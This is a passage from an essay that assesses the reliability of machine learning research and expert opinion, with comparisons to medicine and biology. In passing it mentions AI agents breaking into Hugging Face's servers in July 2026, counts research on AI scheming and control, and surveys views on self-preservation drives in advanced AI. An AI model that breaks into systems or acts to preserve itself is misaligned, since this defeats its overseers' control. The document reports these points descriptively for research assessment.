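These results don't cover the 11 papers that the team couldn't reproduce. Depending on how many of those 11 methods work, between six and 17 of the 18 methods failed. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 12 reproducible neural methods, and simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

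The main cause was poor tuning of the older methods. Inventors have much more incentive to tune their own method than its rivals. The code for two of the seven papers also showed that the inventors had used the test set to decide how long to train. The problem can spread when later papers use the new method as their baseline. Several later papers compared their methods with a neural method called NeuMF, although tuned simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear method beat it on the other.

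### Metric learning

In metric learning, a network learns to place similar pictures close together, such as photographs of the same bird species. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) compared 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019. They gave each method the same network and the same amount of tuning, did not use the test set for tuning, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

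Many researchers had reported that their new methods improved on the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, by more than 100 percent. The table shows the share of test images whose nearest neighbour was in the same class.

| Pictures | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The newer methods did no better on birds and 4 to 5 percent better, in relative terms, on the other two. On a stricter score, which also counts how well a method ranks the other matching pictures, the best newer method was about 13 percent better on cars. These gains were far smaller than the papers had suggested. Testing all methods under the same conditions can also be unfair to a particular method. One of the 14 did poorly when it trained on 32 pictures at a time but caught up when it trained on 256.

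The old method, contrastive loss, had looked so bad partly because a 2016 paper trained it on only half as many pairs as there were pictures in each batch. A batch of 32 would give 16 pairs out of a possible 496. Most later researchers copied the low scores instead of running the old method themselves. Some also used a better starting network for their own method. Before any metric learning, one common network already scored 48.7 percent on birds and another 41.1 percent, so switching from the weaker network to the stronger could look like a large advance.

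### Reinforcement learning and more recent cases

Luck also has a large effect on the results of training on rewards. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained the same program ten times with identical settings, changing only the random numbers, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed enough to look like the results of different methods. A researcher who compares five runs of an old method with five runs of a new one could therefore report an improvement that doesn't exist.

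In a later re-run in 2021, Agarwal and colleagues covered more than 16 prominent publications. They concluded that many of the methods were not the improvements their inventors had claimed, according to *Position*, the 2025 paper that criticises how conferences handle flawed work.

These re-runs are between five and eight years old, and they may exaggerate the problem, since people are more likely to re-run a group of papers they already distrust. Practice may also have improved. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the share of reproducible papers rose during the years they studied, though their sample was small. But researchers still make the same mistake. *Position* describes a 2024 optimiser (a procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training) that seemed to beat a widely used one until another researcher noticed that nobody had tuned the older one properly. It also cites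 a 2025 critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu of incorrect baseline scores behind recent claims about training language models with reinforcement learning.

In the re-tests of security defences, a skilled attacker looked for weaknesses. In these cases, an ordinary comparison with a properly tuned old method was enough to remove most of the reported gain. If researchers have compared their safety method only with their own versions of older methods, their paper is fairly weak evidence that the method is an improvement.

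### Counting mistakes in papers

Reading a paper takes much less work than re-running its experiments, especially now that language models can do the reading. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two large conferences (ICLR and NeurIPS) and a journal (TMLR). One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and invalid proofs. A second copy rechecked the list, removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be serious. The check did not cover writing quality or the design of experiments.

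It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. Just over half were in mathematics. To find out how many of the flags were right, the researchers examined 316 of them and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. To find out how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers. It found 60 percent of these, which is its recall. Together these figures give a rough estimate of the true number:

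mistakes per paper ≈ flagged mistakes × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

The estimate of 6.5 is rough for two reasons. The 316 flags came from 60 papers that each had at least one potentially serious flag, and the checker may be more or less accurate on other papers. The recall figure was measured on planted mistakes, which could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If the checker finds 80 percent of natural mistakes, the estimate falls to 4.8, and if it finds 40 percent, the estimate rises to 9.7.

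Most of the mistakes are also minor. One paper, for example, gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. About 27 percent of the 2,500 papers had at least one flag that the checker marked as potentially serious. That figure is uncertain too, because people disagree about what is serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. Some mistakes are clearly serious, however. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

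The average number of flagged mistakes per paper at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR from 5.0 to 5.5 in about three years. Longer files explain at most part of the rise. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024, but the number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages. They suspect that haste and overworked reviewers caused the rise, which fits the growth in submissions to ICLR, from 1,013 for 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. A change in what papers contain, such as more mathematics per page, could have the same effect, and the counts aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

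The check cost less than 50 cents per paper, or less than $1,250 for the whole sample. The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were right, so it correctly fixed 65 percent of the confirmed mistakes. Conferences could afford to run such a check on every submission, although people would still have to remove the false alarms.

Human readers have found similar problems in a narrower area. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They checked each paper for nine kinds of problem in design or reporting, such as failing to test a model on data it hadn't trained on. They found 427 problems, a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. Because they chose the papers at random,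 the result should hold for the whole literature on this topic, which they estimate at about 1,585 papers. The average is similar to Bianchi and colleagues' only by coincidence, because Bianchi and colleagues counted problems of any kind rather than nine set kinds.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model receives information that would be unavailable in real use, which makes its measured performance too high. Someone reading a paper usually can't see it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) studies leakage in sciences that use machine learning as a tool, such as medicine and political science, and distinguishes eight types.

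| Type of leakage | What happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers grade the model on the examples it learned from |
| Shared preparation | They fill gaps in the data, or add copies of rare cases, before setting the test set aside |
| Shared choice of inputs | They use the test set when deciding which inputs are useful |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and the test set |
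| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's use of blood pressure drugs |
| Leakage through time | A forecasting model trains on data from after the events it has to predict |
| Dependence | Images of the same patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Biased test sample | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

Kapoor and Narayanan's main case is the prediction of civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and these four were the only ones that claimed a clear advantage for the complex models.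 All four had appeared in leading journals.

Three of the four errors had the same source. In the first paper, 95 percent of the test data were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test data together, so the filled-in values could carry information from one set to the other. Two later teams reused the filled-in data. The fourth team gave its models inputs that were close proxies for civil war, which produced nearly perfect accuracy.

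Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers. In three of them, the complex models then did no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, the advantage over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no model beat the simple rule that this year will be like last year. The errors were in the code and data, so a reviewer who read only the papers would have missed them.

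*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of their survey, counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The published version lowered this to 294. One reason appears to be that the earlier version counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology research, while Kapoor and Narayanan now count 16 of them. They have kept adding reviews to a Princeton University website with the same title as the 2022 version, and by May 2024 these covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

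The count of 648 is a lower bound on the number of affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan could include a field only if someone had already reviewed it and they could find the review. Such reviews are hard to find because each field has its own words for the errors. Most reviewers also read the papers but not the code.

The list can't establish a rate of leakage either. It draws on 41 reviews, and 21 of them omit the number of papers examined. The other 20 found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent, but the share in individual reviews ranges from 15 to 100 percent. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the affected papers. People also tend to review fields where they suspect a problem, so the fields on the list may have more leakage than average.

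Leakage is well known in machine learning. Competition organisers prevent much of it by withholding the test data, and companies can try out a model on a small scale before relying on it. Scientists who build their own models usually have all of the data and often can't do either. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that these scientists fill in a form of 21 questions about how they built and tested a model. Answering them would have revealed the errors in all four civil war papers, but nobody can check the answers unless the researchers share their code and data. As of 2023, no remedy was in general use across these sciences. Specialists can therefore be familiar with a failure mode while the people who adopt their tools keep rediscovering it.

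### A fault in shared software

An error in widely used software can affect thousands of projects. One of the best-known cases involves PyTorch, a free toolkit that most machine learning researchers use. People who train image models often crop, flip or recolour each picture at random to make the training data more varied. PyTorch can prepare the pictures with several worker programs at the same time, and on Linux each worker starts as a copy of the main program.

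Many researchers drew their random numbers from NumPy, a separate library for numerical work. NumPy's generator calculates each number from an internal state, so two generators with the same state produce the same sequence. Every worker started with a copy of the same state and so produced the same "random" numbers. With four workers, 1,000 pictures would get only 250 different sets of random changes. PyTorch also normally started new workers for each pass through the data, again from the same state. After 100 passes, a model might have trained with the same 250 sets of changes instead of 100,000 different ones.

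Users reported the problem to PyTorch's developers in early 2018, and the documentation told people how to avoid it, but few did. In April 2021 an engineer, Tanel Pärnamaa, searched more than 100,000 public projects that used PyTorch. Among those that combined the relevant features and were simple enough to analyse automatically, over 95 percent had the fault, including PyTorch's own tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The developers changed the default behaviour about two months later, in version 1.9.

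The fault caused no crash or error message. It gave the model less variety than its makers intended, which would often lower its accuracy a little, and a researcher with no correct run for comparison would have no reason to notice. The damage to most results was probably modest, but the fix came more than three years after the first reports, and a warning in the documentation did very little in the meantime. Once the developers changed the default, anyone who installed the new version was protected, whether or not they knew about the problem.

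### How corrections reach the record

*Position* points out that the large machine learning conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper after publication, and no standard way to attach a correction to one. It proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers would submit criticisms of earlier work for peer review. The criticised researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link each accepted criticism to the original paper.

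*Position* gives several examples of where critiques of published papers now appear. In 2022 the ICML conference gave an award to a paper on training models without exposing private data. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, but they did so in a preprint, which didn't have comparable standing. The researcher who discovered the badly tuned optimiser reported it only on Twitter, believing that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Another critique appeared in a smaller journal and has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticises.

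One objection to the proposed track is that important criticism already gets published, and Agarwal and colleagues won an award for theirs. This is true of some critiques, but a list of published ones can't show how many researchers gave up or never tried. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. *Position* answers that reviewers should accept only substantial criticism and hear from the people criticised.

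Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence against adversarial examples had failed, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. *Position* recommends strict review and perhaps several rounds of discussion. This would help, but it would take more time from reviewers, who already have too little.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal, as *Position* admits, and several examples come from its own authors' disputes. These anecdotes can't show how often conferences leave serious errors uncorrected. The lack of an official procedure is easier to establish, because it depends on the conferences' rules.

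*Position* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, in a track for papers that argue for a point of view. The conference also held a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* (NeurIPS, 2025), on the paper's refutations proposal and two others. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 to get researchers to repeat published experiments, and NeurIPS made it an official track for 2026. In the announcement, *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation, but doesn't mention the refutations proposal. The track may therefore simply be the next step for a challenge that had been growing for eight years.

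The new track is narrower than the proposed one. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track is an experiment, and a paper must first pass review at TMLR. Accepted papers get a place at the December 2026 conference but not in its proceedings. The rules don't provide for linking a failed reproduction to the original paper. Submissions must also concern work published since 2025, so a re-run like the one in metric learning, which went back 13 years, would not have qualified.

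Specialist meetings have also begun to invite this kind of work. RecSys, the leading conference on recommender systems, issued a *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* (Mauro, 2026), asking for papers that repeat or analyse earlier results. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work, asks entrants in its 2026 challenge to compare published results with random and trivial baselines. Two of the seven recommender methods re-run in 2019 did worse than a trivial baseline, the list of popular items, on at least one dataset.

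## Head counts and surveys of researchers

Re-runs and audits deal with individual papers. People who say the field is dealing with a concern may be arguing more broadly that thousands of capable researchers work on related problems, so some are probably working on this one. Counts of researchers and papers can test part of that argument. Surveys can show whether researchers have heard of the concern and what they think of it.

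### How much safety work goes uncounted

In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. Such estimates helped convince Gavin Leech that AI safety was the best thing to work on. But in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech argued that they were too low because they covered mainly people connected with the effective altruism movement and left out academics whose research might help unintentionally.

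By AI safety, Leech meant anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A researcher who helps image classifiers cope with noisy pictures usually has no such aim. Leech argued that some of this research will help anyway, and that universities have so many AI researchers that even a small fraction of their work could match the output of the dedicated ones. The formula for that fraction is

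relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

- *C* is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable.
- *S* is the share that tries to make present systems safe, which Leech calls short-term safety.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- *SL* is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with the control of AGI.

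Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Suppose there were 90,000, with *C* at 90 percent, *S* at 5 percent and both overlaps at 10 percent (these inputs are invented). Then

relevant share = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.009 + 0.005 = 1.4%

That is the equivalent of 1,260 researchers. Leech also assumed their work is 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which reduces the figure to 252.

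For comparison, Leech found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on controlling advanced AI. Leech knew of 37 who did this research full-time. A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. The longest list had 778 names, but many of those people were inactive or worked on other risks. With these inputs, the uncounted academics contribute more than the dedicated researchers do.

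The next table keeps *C* and *S* the same and changes only the overlaps.

| *CS* | *SL* | Relevant share | Researchers out of 90,000 | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.14% | 122 | 24 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.68% | 612 | 122 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.4% | 1,260 | 252 |
| 30% | 10% | 3.2% | 2,880 | 576 |
| 30% | 30% | 9.6% | 8,640 | 1,728 |

The answers differ by a factor of about 70, and it's hard to rule out any of these inputs. *SL* matters most because it multiplies both terms. If research on present systems turned out to be irrelevant to AGI, *SL* would be zero and so would the total, however many academics there were. Leech acknowledged this, warned that the model's average outputs "are not to be trusted", and invited readers to put in their own numbers. The model makes it plausible that the uncounted contribution is substantial, but we can't use it to determine how large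 that contribution is.

### The replies to Leech

A commenter named Buck thought Leech had perhaps a 30 percent chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. Buck's main objection was that the core problems probably need people who are deliberately trying to solve them, and that researchers with other aims probably won't help much. Buck guessed that dedicated researchers were doing about 70 percent of the work by value. If there were 100 of them, everyone else would contribute as much as about 43 dedicated researchers. Spread over the 1,260 researchers in the example, that implies a discount of about 97 percent instead of 80 percent.

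Buck also used Leech's own examples. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training, but had rated two contributions that the dedicated community made in 2019 alone as more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones that came to mind, so there were probably many more, but agreed that weighting research by its value would be better than counting heads.

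Nobody in the discussion had a good way to do that weighting. Another commenter, Vojta, thought research might be only 10 percent less useful when the researcher doesn't have the long-term problem in mind, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98 percent. In the example, that range gives a weighted count of between 25 and 1,134 researchers.

Other replies agreed that related work exists but denied that it makes the problem less neglected. One commenter noted that many academics study animals, yet it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours added that most problems benefit from related research, so such research is a reason to rank AI safety lower only if AI safety benefits more than other problems do. Leech answered that the absolute amount of related research matters too, because safety researchers should plan differently if thousands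 of people are about to join them. Leech had not claimed that the estimate should change anyone's priorities much, since safety research would still be tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable.

The most useful reply for someone checking a single concern was about how the parts of the problem fit together. Neglecting one of two lines of research may not matter if they are alternative solutions, but if both are necessary, a thousand people working on one can't make up for nobody working on the other. Leech agreed, and said the argument didn't remove the need for direct work.

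A later commenter, Dan, thought that Leech had missed a large contribution from companies. Dan was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, where they performed poorly on unusual images. Dan's team had to build more models to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. Dan argued that every major company using such models has strong commercial reasons to solve problems like this. But Dan believed that at least 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions revealed very little about how the models work, even though the number of papers was growing fast.

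Leech agreed that industry would matter more than universities, and cited a similar argument from Ben Garfinkel. A cleaning robot that is rewarded only for removing dust might rip open a cushion to get the dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so its maker has to solve that part of the problem before selling anything. This is a good reason to expect companies to fix failures that customers can see, but a weaker reason to expect fixes for failures that customers can't see or that appear only in more capable systems. Leech also worried that a method good enough for weak systems might not be good enough for strong ones.

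### Counting safety papers

Counts of safety papers depend heavily on the definition of safety. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. The annual number roughly quadrupled over the period. A newer ETO table, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024 and gives their share as 21 percent, which implies a total of about 56,000.

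ETO's deliberately broad definition includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. It leaves out most privacy research and most abstract arguments about ethics. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, and a program trained partly on keyword rules then sorted the rest, with some false positives.

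Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review covers research up to almost the same date and kept 383 papers. They searched two databases for AI papers with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive or whose results applied to only one narrow use. ETO would probably count a paper on removing racial bias from a loan-scoring program, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would exclude it if its results applied only to loans.

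ETO's total is more than 100 times as large as theirs. Some of that gap comes from searching different collections, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the definition. Still, people can cite a source for either "hundreds" or "tens of thousands" of safety papers.

The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), covers all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes. The safety class covered risks from the most advanced models and AI with the wrong aims. Fairness was a separate class, and topics such as reliability and explainability shared another. The model put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

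| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2023 the share was 215 papers out of 22,661, or just under 1 percent, about half of ETO's figure for a similar period. The share has since grown enough that safety is no longer a fringe topic at these conferences. The classifier saw only titles and abstracts, so part of the rise may come from researchers describing similar work in newly fashionable terms, but this probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 101 papers to 999.

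Leech predicted that ordinary researchers would eventually do more safety work than the dedicated community, and the conference data support this. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. The search probably missed about a tenth of such links, which is too few to change the conclusion. But the ordinary researchers presented their work as relevant to safety, so the data don't measure how much people contribute by accident, which was the subject of Leech's model.

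The growth is also uneven. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and methods for training models to behave as intended for another 457. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception and only nine on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Someone worried about control would learn almost nothing from the 8.3 percent figure. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, so finding only nine papers doesn't prove that control is neglected.

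Company research is particularly hard to count. Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, ranks eighth among companies in ETO's table, with 93 safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Counting what companies post on their websites helps only a little. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI for 2016 to 2025 and 86 from Anthropic for 2021 to 2025, and classified them by title alone. A title doesn't show whether two people or 50 did the work, and companies don't publish everything they do.

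### Whether researchers know the concerns

Even a field with many safety papers may have members who have never read one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10 percent of those emailed replied.

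Field asked, "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?" There were five possible answers, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The concepts were:

- The alignment problem: how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
- Scalable oversight: how people can supervise systems that are becoming more capable than they are.
- Instrumental convergence: the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is.
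- Coherent extrapolated volition: a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

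The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The 21 percent are those who claimed to know it at least fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the term without knowing more.

Researchers can know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for training a model to make fewer errors on its examples, which most of them do every day. And 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. That is close to what instrumental convergence means, and some of those who agreed apparently didn't know the term.

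People can also know a term well without having examined the arguments behind it, and the survey didn't test anyone's knowledge. Field separately asked people how far they agreed with nine statements based on the most common objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers.

Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. But quoting only one of the two results can make the field look worried or dismissive. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 percent agreed that "we can always just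 turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. There is some evidence for this. Of the people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the first group contained only about 26 people, about four of whom agreed. It probably also included most of the safety researchers in the sample, who strongly rejected the statement. Field had recruited most of these researchers through a safety fellowship. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

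The cause could also run the other way, because someone who already thinks the risks are overstated has little reason to read about them. Field's survey included a small experiment in which each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good explanation might have had a larger effect. But one short passage does little to correct ignorance, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

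The low response rate is a more serious limitation. Of those who replied, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned. The true figure would be about 8 percent if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, and about 98 percent if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires assuming that people who replied resemble those who didn't. Field thinks people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, fewer than 21 percent of researchers in general knew instrumental convergence well.

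In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran an earlier and much larger survey, which asked thousands of published AI researchers for their forecasts but didn't measure how familiar they were with safety research. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent. That makes it hard to claim that the field as a whole had considered the danger and dismissed it, though the estimates could reflect either careful study or a general impression. Field warns that survey results in this area go out of date within a few years, and both surveys came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

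### The open letter of July 2026

One week after OpenAI disclosed that incident, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate in the future, not for a slowdown now.

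On the first day, 1,134 people signed, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, so support was not limited to junior staff.

Signatures are weaker evidence of what researchers think than even a survey with a 10 percent response rate. Field knew how many people had received the questions, but nobody knows how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign. The signers would be 13 percent of readers if 10,000 employees read it, but 66 percent if only 2,000 did. Readers who disagreed had no way to record that on the letter. Everyone who signed accepted the same wording, whatever their reasons, and an employee may find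 it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, when the chief executive has already signed.

Signing does take more commitment than answering an anonymous question, and the signatories know their own companies' work better than most academics do. Their request is therefore useful but narrow evidence that more than a thousand people at the companies closest to the problem had noticed it and wanted their government to help develop tools that they evidently did not think were ready.

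## How often other mature fields missed failures, and for how long

Surveys and open letters record what researchers think now, but it can take decades to find out whether a field's confidence was justified. Most of the AI systems that people worry about are only a few years old. Other fields have longer records, and the most useful studies of those fields either examine every case in a defined set, including those where the field was right, or measure how long errors lasted.

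### Treatments that failed a later test

Doctors often adopt a treatment because it makes biological sense or early studies looked good. A medical reversal happens when a later study finds that an established practice is no better than a simpler or older alternative.

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) counted reversals of medical practice in one leading journal. They reviewed all 2,044 original articles from 2001 to 2010, of which 1,344 dealt with a medical practice.

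| Result | New practices | Established practices |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the alternative | 756 (77%) | 138 (38%) |
| No better | 165 (17%) | 146 (40%) |
| Inconclusive | 60 (6%) | 79 (22%) |
| Total | 981 | 363 |

The 40 percent failure rate can't be extended to all of medicine, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt, and a surprising result is easier to publish in a leading journal. Publication bias probably also raises the success rate of the new practices. But the count does include studies that confirmed an established practice. Of the 284 established practices with a clear result, 51 percent failed, so if doubt prompted most of these studies, the doubters were right about half the time.

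*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) continued the count to 2017 and added two more journals. It included only randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Of the 3,017 trials, 1,644 tested an established practice, and 396 of those (24 percent) overturned it. Reviews of the wider evidence confirmed 209 of these reversals, or 13 percent of the 1,644 trials. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices in leading cancer journals, also 13 percent.

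When someone tests an established practice, it fails between 13 and 40 percent of the time, depending on the journals and how much confirmation one requires. Some of these reversals are debatable. In a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, the women offered screening had 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the result was compatible with anything from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the trial didn't demonstrate a benefit, though a larger trial might have.

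A much clearer reversal involved thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke, although hardly anyone had tested them on stroke patients. A 2009 trial with about 2,500 patients found clots in 10 percent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who didn't. Side effects occurred in 5 percent of patients with stockings and 1 percent of those without. The stockings had come into wide use after a trial published in 2000, so this error lasted about nine years. The reviews don't show how long such errors typically last, because they record when a practice failed a test but not when doctors adopted it.

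Who funds a trial also seems to matter. Industry was the sole funder of 9 percent of the trials that produced reversals, although it funded 35 to 49 percent of all trials registered from 2006 to 2014. Even a clear result doesn't end a practice at once. Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that doctors give up ineffective practices slowly and with resistance. Prasad and Ioannidis warn in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (2014) that a practice's defenders may distort the evidence.

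### Cells with the wrong name

Biologists do much of their work on cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. One of the oldest, HeLa, comes from a tumour that doctors sampled from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. A scientist may then publish work on "liver cells" that are really HeLa.

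According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa cells had replaced the original cells in 18 other cell lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa cells in more than 40. Their colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

Fifty years after Gartler's report, Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers that used any of 451 cell lines known to be misidentified and with no genuine stock left. They found 32,755, roughly 0.7 percent of all papers on cells. Up to a tenth of these may be search errors, but the search also missed papers that name the cells only in the main text. Of the papers found, 57 percent were written since 2000. The literature as a whole has grown too, so this doesn't prove that the share is rising, but the problem clearly persists.

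One of these lines, ALVA-31, was supposed to be a new line of prostate cancer cells. In 2001 researchers discovered that it was identical to an older line, PC-3. Of 22 later papers that refer to ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only two mention the mistake. The latest appeared in 2016. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 cells to make sure that the results didn't depend on the type of cell, but the two lines were the same.

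*Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 6 Adenoid Cystic Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports tests on six cell lines widely used to study adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer. None of them came from that cancer. Three were HeLa (cervical cancer), one was human bladder cancer, one came from a mouse and one from a rat.

*Cell line authentication* reports a more recent check of 747 manuscripts submitted for publication over three years, which found that at least 5.2 percent of the 4,138 human cell lines in them were misidentified. This is higher than Horbach and Halffman's 0.7 percent largely because they divided by all papers that mention cells, rather than by the number of human cell lines in a set of manuscripts. About 65 percent of the manuscripts were submitted without valid proof of what the cells were.

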